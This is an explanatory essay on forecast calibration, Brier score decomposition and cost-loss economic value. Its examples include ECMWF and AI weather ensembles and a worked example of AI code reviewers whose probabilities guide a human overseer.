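# Which kind of calibration a person acting on AI advice needs

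## Calibration, stakes and the point at which advice changes a decision

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster says "60% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about sixty of them. The idea comes from meteorology, where people have argued over how to score forecasts since the nineteenth century. It matters again because AI models now attach probabilities to many of their outputs. For example, an image classifier may estimate the probability that a patient has a tumour, and a code-review model may estimate the probability that a software change will break something.

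An adviser here is a model that states a probability, and the overseer is the person who decides whether to act on it and who bears, or answers for, the result. Overseers want to know whether the probabilities are safe to act on, and developers usually answer with a calibration score. But a calibration score averages over all cases, while a decision depends on whether the probability is above or below the threshold at which acting becomes worthwhile. An adviser can therefore score well overall and still be wrong around that threshold. It can also score badly without harming the overseer, if its errors never move a probability across the threshold.

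### Calibration and expected calibration error

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the formal definition. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the probability the adviser states for case x. The adviser is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever states,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v they give, the event happens in a share v of the cases that got v. This condition applies to the cases as a group and doesn't determine the forecast for any single case. Gopalan and Hu point out that two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each number describes a different group of days.

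A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one day from another. If it rains on 30% of days and the forecaster says 30% every morning, rain follows that forecast 30% of the time, but someone making a decision about Tuesday learns nothing specific to that day. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the same example, a predictor that ignores its input and repeats the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), to separate calibration from informativeness. Because calibration is assessed on average over many cases, a disease-risk model can also be calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated for the few with a particular medical history.

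Real advisers are never perfectly calibrated, so practitioners measure the gap, most often with the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average absolute difference between each stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the adviser states that probability. This is easy to compute when an adviser uses only five or ten distinct probabilities. AI models mostly output continuous values, so almost every case gets a different probability, and analysts have to group the cases into bins. Simeone calls the resulting estimate biased and inconsistent because it depends on the number and width of the bins, and no choice of bins both averages out the noise and shows where the miscalibration lies.

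Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some expected calibration error (ECE) in a finite sample. To allow for this, *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI decision models, redraws the outcomes 200 times as if the model's confidences were exactly right. It then divides the measured ECE by the average ECE of the redraws. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of 1 on average, but chance alone can push it to about 1.5.

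### The Brier score and its parts

The other standard measure is older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed, which existing schemes often did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. (The 1950 version sums over "rain" and "no rain" and comes out at twice today's figure.)

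It is easy to check that the score removes the temptation. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and states f expects to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when f = p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score can be used to distinguish an informative forecaster from one who repeats the base rate. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42. But Brier did not present the score as a measure of usefulness. His paper opens with the old complaint that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful. It adds that judging usefulness requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each category, as well as how closely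 stated and observed frequencies match. In Brier's view, the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 and 1.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives compact formulas for them, where F is the forecast and Y is the outcome.

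- Reliability is E[(F − E[Y|F])²], the squared counterpart of ECE. The name is unfortunate, since this is a penalty and zero is the best value.
- Resolution is Var(E[Y|F]), the spread of the true frequencies across the groups that the forecasts create. It is large when the adviser sorts cases into groups that really do differ.
- Uncertainty is Var(Y), which for a yes/no event equals the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the world alone.

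The *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, which runs the World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, notes that a system can have resolution even when its forecasts are wrong, as long as it separates one type of outcome from another.

People's judgments can be split in the same way. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, practised with an AI's predictions shown, and then worked without them. In the one group whose calibration improved, the reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Resolution rose by 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the other groups. So this group seems to have learned mostly to match their stated probabilities to their ability, and much less to tell which cells were cancerous.

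A forecaster who always states the base rate has reliability and resolution terms of zero, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" if it beats that score, which happens when its resolution term exceeds its reliability term. A forecast can pass this test and still not be useful to a person with particular stakes.

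### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists account for the stakes with a simple model of a decision, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. The user must decide whether to protect against a possible bad event. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and it prevents all the damage. Without protection, the event causes a loss L.

Suppose the probability of the event is q. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so qL on average. Acting is cheaper when C < qL, which means when

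q > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio C/L is therefore the user's decision threshold, and it doesn't depend on the forecaster. A road authority that pays 1 to grit a road and loses 8 if an ungritted road freezes should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%, so it should not grit at 10%.

Gopalan and Hu use a slightly different example, in which a person decides whether to carry an umbrella. The penalty is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day, 0.9 for getting wet without it, and zero for carrying it in the rain. If the probability of rain is p, the two options have the same expected penalty when 0.1(1 − p) = 0.9p, which gives p = 0.1. This is the same threshold as with a cost of 0.1 and a loss of 1. In general, the threshold depends on the regret from a false alarm relative to the regret from a miss.

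The rule requires the true frequency behind the stated number, which calibration helps provide. Simeone proves that if an adviser is calibrated, treating its numbers as true probabilities is the best policy for anyone who sees only those numbers. The average loss the user calculates from the numbers in advance is also the average loss they will incur. This guarantee holds on average over cases, and it can be of very little use. An adviser that always states the base rate is calibrated, for example, but the best policy for its user is to take the same action every time.

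And a user can do that without an adviser. Knowing only the base rate, the user either always acts, at a cost of C per case, or never acts, at an average cost of base rate × L, and picks the cheaper. Advice has to beat this baseline before it is worth anything. At the other end stands perfect foresight, where the user acts only when the event is coming and pays base rate × C. (Relative economic value is the share of the distance between the two that a forecast covers.)

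Thresholds in practice tend to be low, because people protect themselves when protection is cheap beside the disaster. Richardson collects the few published estimates:

- raisin drying, 0.03
- orchards, 0.02 to 0.05
- fuel loading of aircraft, 0.01 to 0.12
- winter road gritting, 0.125.

The model minimises average expense, but some people have other aims. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through a month of daily warnings for a hazard with a base rate of 1 in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 1 in 10. Average loss was lowest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but minimising the losses of a really bad month took a false-alarm rate of 23%. An overseer who fears ruin more than expense should probably act at probabilities somewhat below C/L.

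### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three meanings of "good" that people tend to confuse. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts.

ECE, the Brier score and resolution all measure the quality of forecasts. The Brier score also encourages consistency between what forecasters believe and what they report, since honest forecasts get the best expected score. None of these scores measures a forecast's value, because value depends on the costs and losses of the person acting on it, which the scores don't take into account.

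Quality gets most of the attention partly because outsiders can measure it. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They said they could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments, and could not quantify value because they had not studied the users.

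A forecast's quality does not determine its value. The WMO group's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Conversely, a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores poorly on most measures, yet a forecaster writing the public bulletin may still find it very useful. Murphy warned that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and may not even be monotonic, at least when people reduce quality to a single number. A better score can therefore go with worse decisions, and examples of this are easy to produce.

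### Three AI reviewers and one overseer

Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 changes to a company's software. A second AI, the reviewer, assigns each change a probability of harm, and the overseer then holds the change or lets it pass. Holding a change always prevents the harm but means a loss of 1 unit in delay and staff time. Letting a harmful change pass means a loss of 50 units. Holding is therefore the better choice when the probability of harm is above a threshold of 1/50, or 0.02.

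Seventy-seven of the changes are harmful, but nobody knows which. Without advice, the overseer holds everything, because that gives a loss of 1,000, while letting everything through would give a loss of 77 × 50 = 3,850. An overseer who knew which changes were harmful would hold only those, for a loss of 77. Here are three possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Stated probability (number of changes, harmful ones among them) | ECE | Brier score | Overseer's total cost |
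|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 (900, 27); 0.5 (100, 50) | 0.018 | 0.0516 | 1,450 |
| B | 0.03 (900, 27); 0.9 (100, 50) | 0.04 | 0.0672 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.005 (600, 3); 0.08 (300, 24); 0.5 (100, 50) | 0 | 0.0501 | 550 |
| None | hold everything | – | – | 1,000 |

Reviewer A slightly underestimates the risk in the large group. It gives a probability of 0.01 where the true frequency is 27/900 = 0.03, a gap of 0.02 over nine tenths of the changes, so its ECE is 0.018. But the threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so the overseer passes all 900 changes when the true frequency would justify holding them. The 27 harmful changes lose 50 each, or 1,350, and the changes held add 100, for a total loss of 1,450, which is 450 more than with no reviewer.

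Reviewer B is accurate about the large group but badly overestimates the risk in the small one, stating a 0.9 probability of harm where half the changes are harmful. This error doesn't affect the decision, because the overseer should hold a change at either 0.5 or 0.9, and does. The overseer also holds at 0.03. B's advice therefore has no value here, since it always leads to the same action as no advice.

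A beats B on both scores, but the overseer would be better off with B. Squaring the errors widens A's lead, since B's gap of 0.4 then counts 400 times as much as A's gap of 0.02. Yet correcting A's 0.01 to 0.03 would save the overseer 450, while correcting B's 0.9 to 0.5 would save nothing. For an overseer whose cost of holding a change was 35, the threshold would be 0.7, and A's error would be harmless. B's inflated 0.9 would lead that overseer to hold a hundred changes at a cost of 3,500, when letting them pass would cost 2,500.

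A is also dangerous because its stated probabilities give the overseer no way to tell beforehand that using it will lead to a larger loss than using C. Its probabilities imply 9 harmful changes among the 900, for a loss of 450, plus 100 for the changes held, or 550 in total. C's probabilities imply the same total. The actual loss is 550 with C, as calibration guarantees, but 1,450 with A.

A and B treat those 900 changes alike, but C separates 600 nearly safe ones, with a 0.005 probability of harm, from 300 with a probability of 0.08. The threshold of 0.02 falls between the two, so the overseer can pass the 600, accepting 3 harmful changes and a loss of 150, and hold the other 400.

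The decomposition shows how little of this is reflected in the score. Uncertainty is 0.077 × 0.923 = 0.0711 for every reviewer. A and B have the same resolution, 0.0199, because they sort the changes into the same two groups, and C's is only slightly higher at 0.0210. With perfect recalibration, A or B would have a Brier score of 0.0512 against C's 0.0501. Many people would dismiss that difference as noise, yet the cost falls from 1,000 to 550. A and B also pass the 2013 paper's test of usefulness, because they score below 0.0711. A reviewer that stated 0.077 for every change would fail that test but cost the overseer 450 less than A.

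Even among calibrated reviewers, the one with the better Brier score is not always the better adviser. Suppose reviewer D correctly assigns 0.03 to the large group and splits the small group in two. It assigns 0.38 to 50 changes, of which 19 are harmful, and 0.62 to the other 50, of which 31 are harmful. D is perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.0213 and a Brier score of 0.0498, both slightly better than C's. But every number D assigns is above 0.02, so the overseer holds every change, for a total loss of 1,000.

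D would be the better choice for someone with a holding cost of 25, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Letting everything pass would then cost 3,850. D lowers that to 3,550, and C saves nothing. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* makes the general point that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

D has the better Brier score because the score amounts to an average over a crowd of users. Suppose every user has a loss of 1, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the adviser states f, a user with threshold t pays t if f is above t, and otherwise pays y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The average payment is f²/2 + y(1 − f), which equals half the squared error plus y/2. A lower Brier score therefore means a lower average payment for this crowd. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*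 states the corresponding result for the Brier skill score, which rescales the Brier score against the base-rate forecast.

D's extra distinction, between 0.38 and 0.62, matters to the 24% of the crowd whose thresholds lie in that range. C's extra distinction, between 0.005 and 0.08, matters to 7.5%, including our overseer, the raisin growers and the orchardists. These people need an adviser who can distinguish 0.005 from 0.03. Both forecasts are extreme, so Brier's remark that the most useful forecasts are near the extremes needs a qualification here. When nobody knows the users' stakes, one can look for the user who suffers most, as Calibration Decision Loss does. When the threshold is known, net benefit scores the advice at that threshold.

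Binning can completely hide errors around a low threshold. Suppose a reviewer looks at C's three groups and states 0.045 for the 600 nearly safe changes and 0 for the 300 riskier ones, which is the wrong way round. The average stated probability over the 900 is 0.03, which matches the observed frequency. With 15 equal bins, as in *TypedBench*, both values fall into the same bin and the measured ECE is zero. The overseer holds the nearly safe changes and passes the riskier ones, 24 of which are harmful, for a total loss of 1,900.

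*TypedBench* reports the cost of decisions alongside its calibration scores. It compares a policy of choosing the most likely answer with one of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, and treats the saving as the value of calibration. The saving is real, because the first policy ignores the stakes. For B, the first policy passes the 900 changes at 0.03 and costs 1,450, while the second costs 1,000, which puts the value of calibration at 450. But the overseer could also have kept the cost to 1,000 by holding every change, without asking B.

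## European ensemble weather forecasts: the same forecast is worth different amounts to different users

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model dozens of times for each forecast. Each run starts from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere and uses slightly different settings for the model's physics, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere or the exact settings. Over a few days, these small differences grow into different weather. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 members in most of the studies below.

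Forecasters get a probability from an ensemble by counting. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an AI ensemble for extreme rain over the next six hours, writes the rule out. With K members, the probability that the rain rate reaches a threshold ρ is

p = (number of members with a rain rate of at least ρ) / K.

If 6 of 50 ensemble members show heavy rain in Milan on Thursday, the forecast probability is 12%. This number may not be calibrated, because all the members share the model's faults and may be too similar to one another. But forecasters can usually correct it using past records. If heavy rain has followed only 8% of past 12% forecasts, they can change a 12% forecast to 8%.

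ECMWF has also long issued a single forecast that predicts either rain or no rain, and many users preferred it in the early years of ensembles. Richardson reports two common complaints about probabilities. One was that people with a yes/no decision have no use for them, and the other was that different scores can lead to different conclusions about how good they are. The second complaint was fair. For large pressure-pattern anomalies in spring 2002, the Brier skill score showed no skill in the ensemble beyond day 8, while another standard score was still above 40% on day 10. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast using relative economic value, a measure that helps with both complaints.

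### Relative economic value

The base rate of the event is o, and the user's cost-loss ratio C/L is α. The hit rate H is the share of events for which the user took protective action. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which the user took protective action.

The user pays C for every hit and every false alarm, and L for every miss. Dividing everything by L, the average expense per case is

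E(forecast) = α[oH + (1 − o)F] + o(1 − H).

The possible saving runs from the base-rate baseline, E(base rate) = min(α, o), to perfect foresight, E(perfect) = αo. Relative economic value is the share of it that the forecast delivers:

V = [E(base rate) − E(forecast)] / [E(base rate) − E(perfect)].

A perfect forecast has V = 1, and a forecast no better than the base rate has V = 0. V is negative if the user would have been better off ignoring the forecast.

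The software overseer of the three reviewers could save at most 1,000 − 77 = 923. Reviewer A's value is therefore (1,000 − 1,450)/923, or about −0.49. B's is 0, and C's is (1,000 − 550)/923, or about 0.49.

Rearranging the formula shows where these values come from. When α is below the base rate,

V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [(1 − α)/α] × [o/(1 − o)],

and when α is above it,

V = H − F × [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − o)/o].

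The miss rate is multiplied in the first case and the false-alarm rate in the second. The overseer's threshold of 0.02 is below the base rate of 0.077, so the first case applies, with a multiplier of 4.1. A has a false-alarm rate of only 0.05 but misses 35% of the harmful changes, so V = 0.95 − 0.35 × 4.1. C has more than six times as many false alarms but misses only 4% of the harmful changes.

### Why a single forecast is worthless to some users

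Meteorologists plot V against C/L to get a value curve, which shows how much one forecast is worth to each possible user. The curve for a yes/no forecast peaks where C/L equals the base rate. Both multipliers are 1 at that point, so the peak value is H − F. This user gains most because always protecting and never protecting cost them the same, so they can't use the base rate alone to choose between the two.

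To the left of the peak, (1 − α)/α grows without limit as α falls toward 0. A user with a tiny C/L can always protect for very little, so even a few misses cost more than the forecast saves in needless protection. To the right, α/(1 − α) grows without limit as α rises toward 1. Protection there costs nearly as much as the damage, so a few false alarms cancel the gain over never protecting.

The formulas also imply that a user benefits (V is positive) only if their C/L lies between the frequency of the event after a "no" forecast and its frequency after a "yes". A yes/no forecast in effect gives the user one of these two probabilities, so it can change a decision only if the user's threshold for acting, C/L, falls between them.

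Richardson's example is ECMWF's control forecast, the ensemble run that starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere. In the winter of 2001–02, its forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall on a day five days ahead gave users with a C/L near 0.3 up to 40% of the possible saving. They had no value to users with a C/L below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. The lower limit implies that it rained after roughly a fifth of the "dry" forecasts. An orchardist with a C/L of 0.05 has to protect even after a "dry" forecast, so the forecast makes no difference.

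An ensemble lets each user choose how many members must show an event before they act. A user who acts when 5 of 50 members show it gets more false alarms but fewer misses than one who waits for 25. In the rain example, the ensemble was worth more than the control forecast to every user, and it had value for a much wider range of users. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, found the same when they compared the ensemble with ECMWF's separate high-resolution forecast for more than 5 mm of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. The high-resolution forecast again had no value for users at either end of the range.

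The value of a forecast to a user depends heavily on the probability at which they act. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* examines six-day forecasts of unusual warmth over Europe in early 1998. A user whose cost of protection was a tenth of the loss it would prevent (a C/L of 0.1) got 40% of the possible saving by acting at a probability of 10%, and none by waiting for 50%. That user would have gained nothing if an agency had turned the ensemble into a single public warning, issued whenever the event was more likely than not.

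NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares a US ensemble of 14 coarse runs with one finer run that used about the same computing power. Users with a C/L between 0.2 and 0.5 did better with the single run one day ahead, but every user did better with the ensemble from three days ahead. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, found that for many users the ensemble's probabilities were worth more than a single forecast made closer to the day.

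These comparisons could be unfair to the single forecast, because anyone can turn it into probabilities using its past errors. If rain followed 20% of the dry forecasts, a dry forecast becomes a 20% chance of rain. Palmer and Richardson accept that this makes the single forecast more valuable, but report that the ensemble is still more valuable several days ahead. NOAA attributes the ensemble's advantage to its ability to show how predictable the weather is on a particular day. Past errors can make a single forecast calibrated, but they give every dry forecast the same chance of rain. The ensemble also separates the safe dry forecasts from the doubtful ones, an ability called resolution.

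Most of Richardson's value curves show potential value, which assumes that each user has found the best threshold for their own C/L. With a calibrated forecast, that threshold is C/L itself, so users who take the probabilities at face value get the full potential value. With a miscalibrated one, they can get much less. An overseer who knew to hold every change that reviewer A rates at 0.01 or more would get a value of 0 from A, while one who takes A's numbers at face value gets −0.49. These curves therefore show what a forecast would be worth to users who had already corrected its calibration errors.

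### What the Brier score averages over

Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier score has an economic meaning. The earlier calculation for a crowd of users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loss of 1 each, gave an average expense of half the Brier score plus o/2. Without a forecast the same crowd would pay o − o²/2 on average, and with perfect foresight o/2. The possible saving is the difference between these, o(1 − o)/2, and the forecast delivers [o(1 − o) − Brier score]/2 of it. Dividing the second by the first gives

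1 − Brier score / [o(1 − o)],

which is the Brier skill score. So the Brier skill score is the crowd's total saving as a share of its total possible saving.

The Brier skill score is the average of V over all cost-loss ratios, with each user's V weighted by what that user stands to save, min(α, o) − αo. This weight is zero when α is 0 or 1 and highest when α equals the base rate, o. Palmer and Richardson describe the score more simply as the average of V, but this is correct only if the average is weighted. For reviewer C, the unweighted average is 0.19, while the weighted average is 0.30, which is C's Brier skill score.

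The result also holds only if everyone has the same L and acts on the stated probabilities at face value. Under those conditions, it can be extended by averaging the Brier score over all possible rainfall thresholds as well, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). ECMWF uses the skill version of this score as a headline measure. Palmer and Richardson interpret the rise in that skill score as a doubling of the ensemble's potential economic value in 15 years. In their illustration, if perfect forecasts would save Europe €100 billion, raising the skill score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion.

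But that depends on users' C/L being spread evenly, and the few published estimates are nearly all below 0.13. In Richardson's results for heavy rain (more than 20 mm in a day), which had a base rate of 2%, the ensemble's Brier skill score five days ahead was only 0.06. Yet users with a C/L near 0.02 could get about 60% of the possible saving. The Brier skill score averages over evenly spread users, most of whom have much higher thresholds that forecasts of a rare event seldom reach.

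The other score in the spring 2002 comparison comes from the ROC curve, a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. For heavy rain the score was 0.65, close to the forecast's value for the best-placed user. Richardson suggests reading the Brier and ROC skill scores as lower and upper bounds on value, though these bounds can only apply to groups of users, since some individuals get no value from the forecast. The ROC curve depends only on how the forecast ranks the cases, so halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged, even though anyone who believed the halved probabilities would make worse decisions.

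When all the users have the same cost/loss ratio (C/L), as the software overseer's colleagues might, the Brier skill score can be a very poor guide to a forecast's value to them. Reviewers A, B and C have Brier skill scores of 0.27, 0.05 and 0.30, but their values to the overseer are −0.49, 0 and 0.49.

### Better accuracy, lower value

In 1987, Murphy and Ehrendorfer studied how a forecast's accuracy relates to its value. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, summarise the finding that accuracy determines value only under several simplifying assumptions, because no single score describes every aspect of accuracy. This holds even for yes/no forecasts of a yes/no event.

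Suppose an orchard has 100 frosts in 1,000 nights. One forecaster catches 50 of them and never gives a false alarm. Another catches all 100 but also gives 50 false alarms. Each is wrong on 50 nights, so both have a Brier score of 0.05. For a grower with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.05, the first forecaster has a value of −0.06 and the second a value of 0.94. For someone with a C/L of 0.8, the values are 0.5 and −1. If the first forecaster improves and catches 60 frosts, they are wrong on only 40 nights and have the better Brier score, but their value to the grower with a C/L of 0.05 is still only 0.16.

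Doswell and Brooks add that some forecasts have little value however good they are, because the user can't act on them. Hailstorm warnings usually come less than an hour ahead, too late to save a crop. A farmer can buy hail insurance, but the base rate of hail matters more for that decision than the forecast does.

When more than two kinds of weather are possible, a more accurate forecast can be worth less to a user, even on a single night. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships*, a paper from 1977, shows this for a fruit grower with three possible actions and three possible states, where frosts and freezes call for different protection. If the only possibilities are frost and no frost, moving a forecast closer to what happens can't lead to a costlier choice between protecting and not protecting.

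The following invented costs show how this can happen. A frost destroys half the crop, a loss of 50, and a freeze destroys all of it, a loss of 100. Light heating costs 5 and protects only against frost. Full heating costs 28 and protects against both.

| Forecast | Mild | Frost | Freeze | Cheapest action on the forecast | Brier score if it freezes | Cost if it freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
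| First | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Full heating | 0.98 | 28 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Light heating | 0.96 | 105 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors over the three states. The second forecast gives the freeze a lower probability, and the grower who follows it loses the crop. It still scores better because it splits the remaining probability between two wrong states, and the squares of two moderate errors add up to less than the square of one large error.

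### How many members are enough?

ECMWF has to decide how many members to run, and here the choice of score affects what it would build. Suppose the true chance of the event on some day is q, and each of K members independently shows it with probability q. The share of members that show it is right on average, but it scatters around q with variance q(1 − q)/K. The expected Brier score for that day is therefore

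q(1 − q) × (1 + 1/K).

The Brier score is 10% worse with 10 members than with an unlimited number, 2% worse with 50 and 1% worse with 100. Richardson gives the example of an ideal ensemble whose Brier skill score would be 1/7, or 0.143, with unlimited members. By this formula, it would score 0.057 with 10 members, 0.126 with 50 and 0.134 with 100. From these scores alone, the second fifty members might well seem to add too little to justify the computing.

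Ensemble size matters to a user with a cost/loss ratio (C/L) of 0.01, who should protect on a day when the true chance of the event is 2%. With 50 members, none will show the event on 36% of such days, and the user will see a forecast of zero, the same as on a day with no risk. With 200 members, that happens on only 2% of such days. The difference has little effect on the Brier score, because the squared gap between 0 and 0.02 is 0.0004.

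In a theoretical study, *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, Richardson (2001) found that for an extreme event that is hard to predict, users with a low cost/loss ratio (C/L) gain significantly when an ensemble grows from 50 to 100 members. The Brier skill score doesn't reveal this gain. When Richardson assumed that users were concentrated at low C/L instead of spread evenly across all values, ensembles of several hundred members still brought potential benefits for an event with a base rate of 1%.

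Small ensembles also make forecasts less well calibrated. When 4 of 10 members show a rare event, the true chance is usually below 40%, because luck has raised the count. Richardson found that sampling too few members makes the probabilities considerably less reliable, even if the distribution behind them is perfectly calibrated. About ten members are too few to expect reliable probabilities. An overseer who asks an AI model the same question ten times and counts the answers would have the same problem, in addition to any fault in the model.

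### Value tests of AI weather models

AI models now produce ensembles, and their developers use the value curve to evaluate them. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's ensemble, reported relative economic value for extreme weather over a wide range of cost-loss ratios. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses the same calculation for a much lighter model. That model's forecasts were worth more than those of ECMWF's ensemble for most weather variables and were competitive with those of FGN, a larger AI model. The value of the forecasts generally fell at longer lead times.

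*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) extends the comparison between ensembles and single forecasts to AI models, for weather that is extreme by local standards. One day ahead, for unusual warmth, the AI ensemble had value for users with cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, and the single AI forecast only from 0.06 to 0.56. For strong wind, the ensemble's peak value was 0.34, against 0.23 for the single forecast, and neither had any value from day 7. The ensemble was not better for every user, because from day 7 its value for warmth shifted towards low cost-loss ratios, while the single forecast kept a little value above about 0.3.

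*Probabilistic Transformers* has each user act when the forecast probability exceeds their own C/L, so calibration errors lower the measured value. *MW-Nowcast* instead tries every available threshold for each C/L and reports the highest value, which is potential value in Richardson's sense. A reader who wants to know whether an adviser's numbers are safe to use without adjustment needs a value curve calculated as in *Probabilistic Transformers*.

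Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, make this concern part of the test. They call a forecast decision-calibrated if the cost a user would expect from it matches the cost the user actually incurs. Judged on average costs, reviewer A fails this test, while B and C pass. But B's advice is worth nothing to the overseer, so the test only makes sense together with the cost itself, which Raeth and Ludwig also report.

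Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI ensemble, over Europe in 2021, using 50 members of each. They couldn't find any weather decision that someone had already written down as a cost function, so they made up plausible ones. In the frost task, a grower loses the crop below some critical temperature. They varied this temperature from −4 to 4 °C, along with the cost of needless protection relative to missed protection.

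The usual scores for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead were nearly the same for both models, but the costs differed. Using the AI ensemble cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive plants. In a similar task about protecting people from heat, using the AI ensemble's forecasts ten days ahead cut costs by up to 9% when the critical temperature was high.

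In a third task, a wind farm had to promise one of ten amounts of power or switch off. The two models differed only slightly here. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds and errors carry similar penalties throughout. That fits Murphy's result, since a broad score should be a better guide when the decision depends on the whole range.

The percentages are the largest differences among many made-up tasks, based on one year of weather. Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different record of past weather, which could matter near a critical temperature. They also measured the gap between expected and actual cost for each forecast before averaging. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually have a gap on a day when the outcome is uncertain, so a smaller gap partly reflects sharper forecasts. The incurred costs are better evidence,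 and they show the same reversal.

### When losses compound and trust falls

The cost-loss model treats every day alike, so a second missed heatwave day causes the same loss as the first, and a user who has just had three false alarms still acts on the fourth warning. In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions. They add one penalty for consecutive misses, because damage can build up, and another for consecutive false alarms, because people may stop believing the warnings.

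The World Bank's *README* (2026) for the study's code gives the design. The penalties grow with the length of the run of errors, either linearly or geometrically with a factor of 2 or 4. The theoretical part uses cost-loss ratios of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. It estimates the number of runs of exactly k errors in n days as

(n − k + 1)(1 − p)²pᵏ,

where p is the chance of an error on any day. With a 5% chance of a miss each day, a year would contain 0.8 runs of two misses on average and 0.04 runs of three. This treats successive days as independent. Heatwaves last for days, and a model that misses the first may well miss the second, so real runs are probably more common than that.

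The practical part compares two single ECMWF forecasts, one from the physics-based high-resolution model (HRES) and one from the AI model AIFS. The five-day-ahead forecasts span March 2024 to March 2025. The events were temperatures and winds above their 90th percentile, or above the 95th in a second analysis. According to Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, the study covered six Asian cities, including Delhi and Bangkok, and six in southern Europe.

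Which model was better depended on the user. In some southern European cities, HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was the better choice when the cost of protection (C) was low compared with the possible loss (L). AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection cost more. The cost-loss model gives the C/L ratio at which the ranking changes. If one model catches one more event for every nine additional false alarms, a user who acts on those ten extra alarms saves L − C once and wastes C nine times, so that model is better for users with a C/L below 0.1 and worse for those above it.

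Devdiscourse reports that AIFS temperature forecasts were often worth more in Bangkok and Mumbai, while HRES temperature forecasts were often worth more in Rome and Athens. Forecasts of extreme wind were generally worth less than forecasts of extreme temperature, and in some cases had little or no positive value once the penalties for repeated errors rose steeply. Olivetti and colleagues found that including the penalties often substantially changed the conclusions drawn from accuracy alone.

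However, the penalty factors of 2 and 4 are assumptions, not measurements of how people in Delhi or Rome respond to false alarms. They show how sensitive value is to a loss of trust. And because both forecasts are yes/no, a user with a very low C/L can't get an earlier warning from either model, as they could from an ensemble.

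## Television rain forecasts and AI confidence that is shifted on purpose

ECMWF tries to make its probabilities match what happens, so its remaining errors are unintentional. Other advisers may deliberately move a probability away from their best estimate because they expect the audience to misread it, or because they think one kind of mistake will hurt the audience more than the other. The Weather Channel, a US television network with a popular website, is a well-documented case, although only part of its shift seems to have been deliberate.

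### Which users a lean towards rain harms

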